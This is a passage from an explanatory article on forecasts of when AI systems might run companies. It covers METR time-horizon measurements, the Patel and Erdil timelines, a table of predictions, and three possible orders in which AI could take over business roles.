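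The true gap is probably smaller. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which Naam reconstructed from an index of general ability. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone, and nobody times people on the same work under controlled conditions, as METR does. Naam also responds to critics who think Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies. Even if the estimated gap is ten times too large, real horizons would still be only about two hours, so a company that planned around 26.7 hours would expect far too much of its AI systems.

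METR has started to measure judgement directly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the older results with longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it. Judgement is therefore improving too, from a lower start. METR's Matt Putz expects the trend on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet give a doubling time for it.

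### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a well-known podcast on AI, shortened his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

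The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date for full automation, 2040, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate of 27 November. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil disagree by less than the ten years between their dates, because Patel forecasts when AI will gain an ability and Erdil forecasts when that ability will be used throughout the economy. AI could match the best chief executives in 2030 and take another decade to replace most ordinary ones. Amodei also expects a delay between ability and use. Fortune reports that he thinks AI will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because companies will take a while to adopt it.

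They disagree mainly about whether mathematics is a good guide to other work. BCG argues that it isn't, because a computer can easily check a proof, but a company has to launch a product to find out whether it was worth launching. BCG adds that today's models generally don't learn from a job while doing it, whereas a new executive does.

Slow feedback would be a bigger obstacle than money to training models on real launches. Suppose a developer gave a model 10,000 real businesses at a time, with $1,000 each, and waited three months to see which survived. It would get 40,000 results a year for at most $40 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But it could act on fresh results only four times a year, and three months is too short to judge most companies. If Patel is right, models will have to learn most of their business judgement from work with faster feedback, which is the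 kind of transfer that Ngo's argument relies on.

Governments could also delay the use of a model that is good enough to run a company. BCG notes that on 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later reversed the order. A foreign company with Fable as its chief executive would have lost its management that day, and its owner would have needed another model or a person ready to take over.

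The table sets out the main predictions, with their status in early December 2026.

| Prediction | Made by | Date given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes up to 90 per cent of code | Amodei, early 2025 | Late 2025 | Largely true at Anthropic, but not across the industry |
| A billion-dollar company with one human employee | Amodei, May 2025 | 2026 | Due on 31 December; Medvi comes closest |
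| A billion-dollar company run entirely by AI agents | Altman | Probably years away | Open |
| AI displaces half of entry-level knowledge workers | Amodei, January 2026 | Within five years | Open |
| AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | 2030 | Open |
| Full automation of work | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 (median) | Open |

### Three possible orders

A forecaster can be right about the order of events and badly wrong about the dates. Drexler and Ngo argued mainly about order, so progress at twice or half the speed they imagined wouldn't settle their dispute. Patel's and Erdil's dates are compatible with any order. Altman's two bets imply a particular order, since the first was about a company with a single human founder and the second was about a company with none.

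#### Assistants first

In this sequence, specialised assistants take over one function after another, and people keep making the decisions that connect them. BCG recommends that companies plan for something close to this. It expects AI to stay uneven, with people supervising it where it is strong and doing the work themselves where it is weak. It notes that the number of software engineers is still rising even though AI now writes a lot of code. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to reach AGI.

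The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. It predates most of the progress that surprised Todd's forecasters, and a model could run many companies without matching the best humans at everything. BCG also makes its money by advising human executives.

An early sign of this order would be a specialised product that stayed ahead of general models through several of their releases. Harvey's return to training its own legal models is some evidence of this, but its new lead is only months old. Another sign would be owners who often overrule their AI systems and turn out to be right. More companies like Medvi would also be a sign, provided that the founder still chooses the products.

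#### General agents first

In this scenario, a single general agent founds or takes over a whole business and runs it at a profit while most established companies still use AI for separate tasks. This would probably happen first in businesses too small to pay a manager, where a bad decision loses little money.

The clearest early sign would be a group of AI-founded businesses that made money on average after paying for the models. All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, so that sign hasn't appeared. Another sign would be an agent that paid less to win each customer over the months.

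#### General models in roles that widen

A company might instead use a general model for one narrow job and gradually give it more to do. A shop could let the model issue customer refunds of up to $50, raise the limit to $500 after a good year, then let it set prices because it has handled customers' complaints. Amodei has described a similar progression, from single agents to teams of agents to organisations of them.

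For the first few years, this would look the same as assistants first. The paths would differ once a better general model came out, when a company on the first path would wait for its suppliers to build the model into their separate products, while a company on this one would rewrite some instructions and give the agent another department. Owners could track the change through the agent's spending limits, the share of its actions that need approval, and how often a person reverses one.

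Some of these signs already exist. Anthropic's plug-ins let one office agent work for several departments, and Steve-001 now has a coordinating agent with authority over its specialists. But an agent that can open every department's files may still have no authority over their budgets.

This order would also be the hardest to put a date on, because nobody would launch an AI chief executive on a particular day. The owner might notice the change only after realising that nobody had rejected any of the agent's proposals in the past year.
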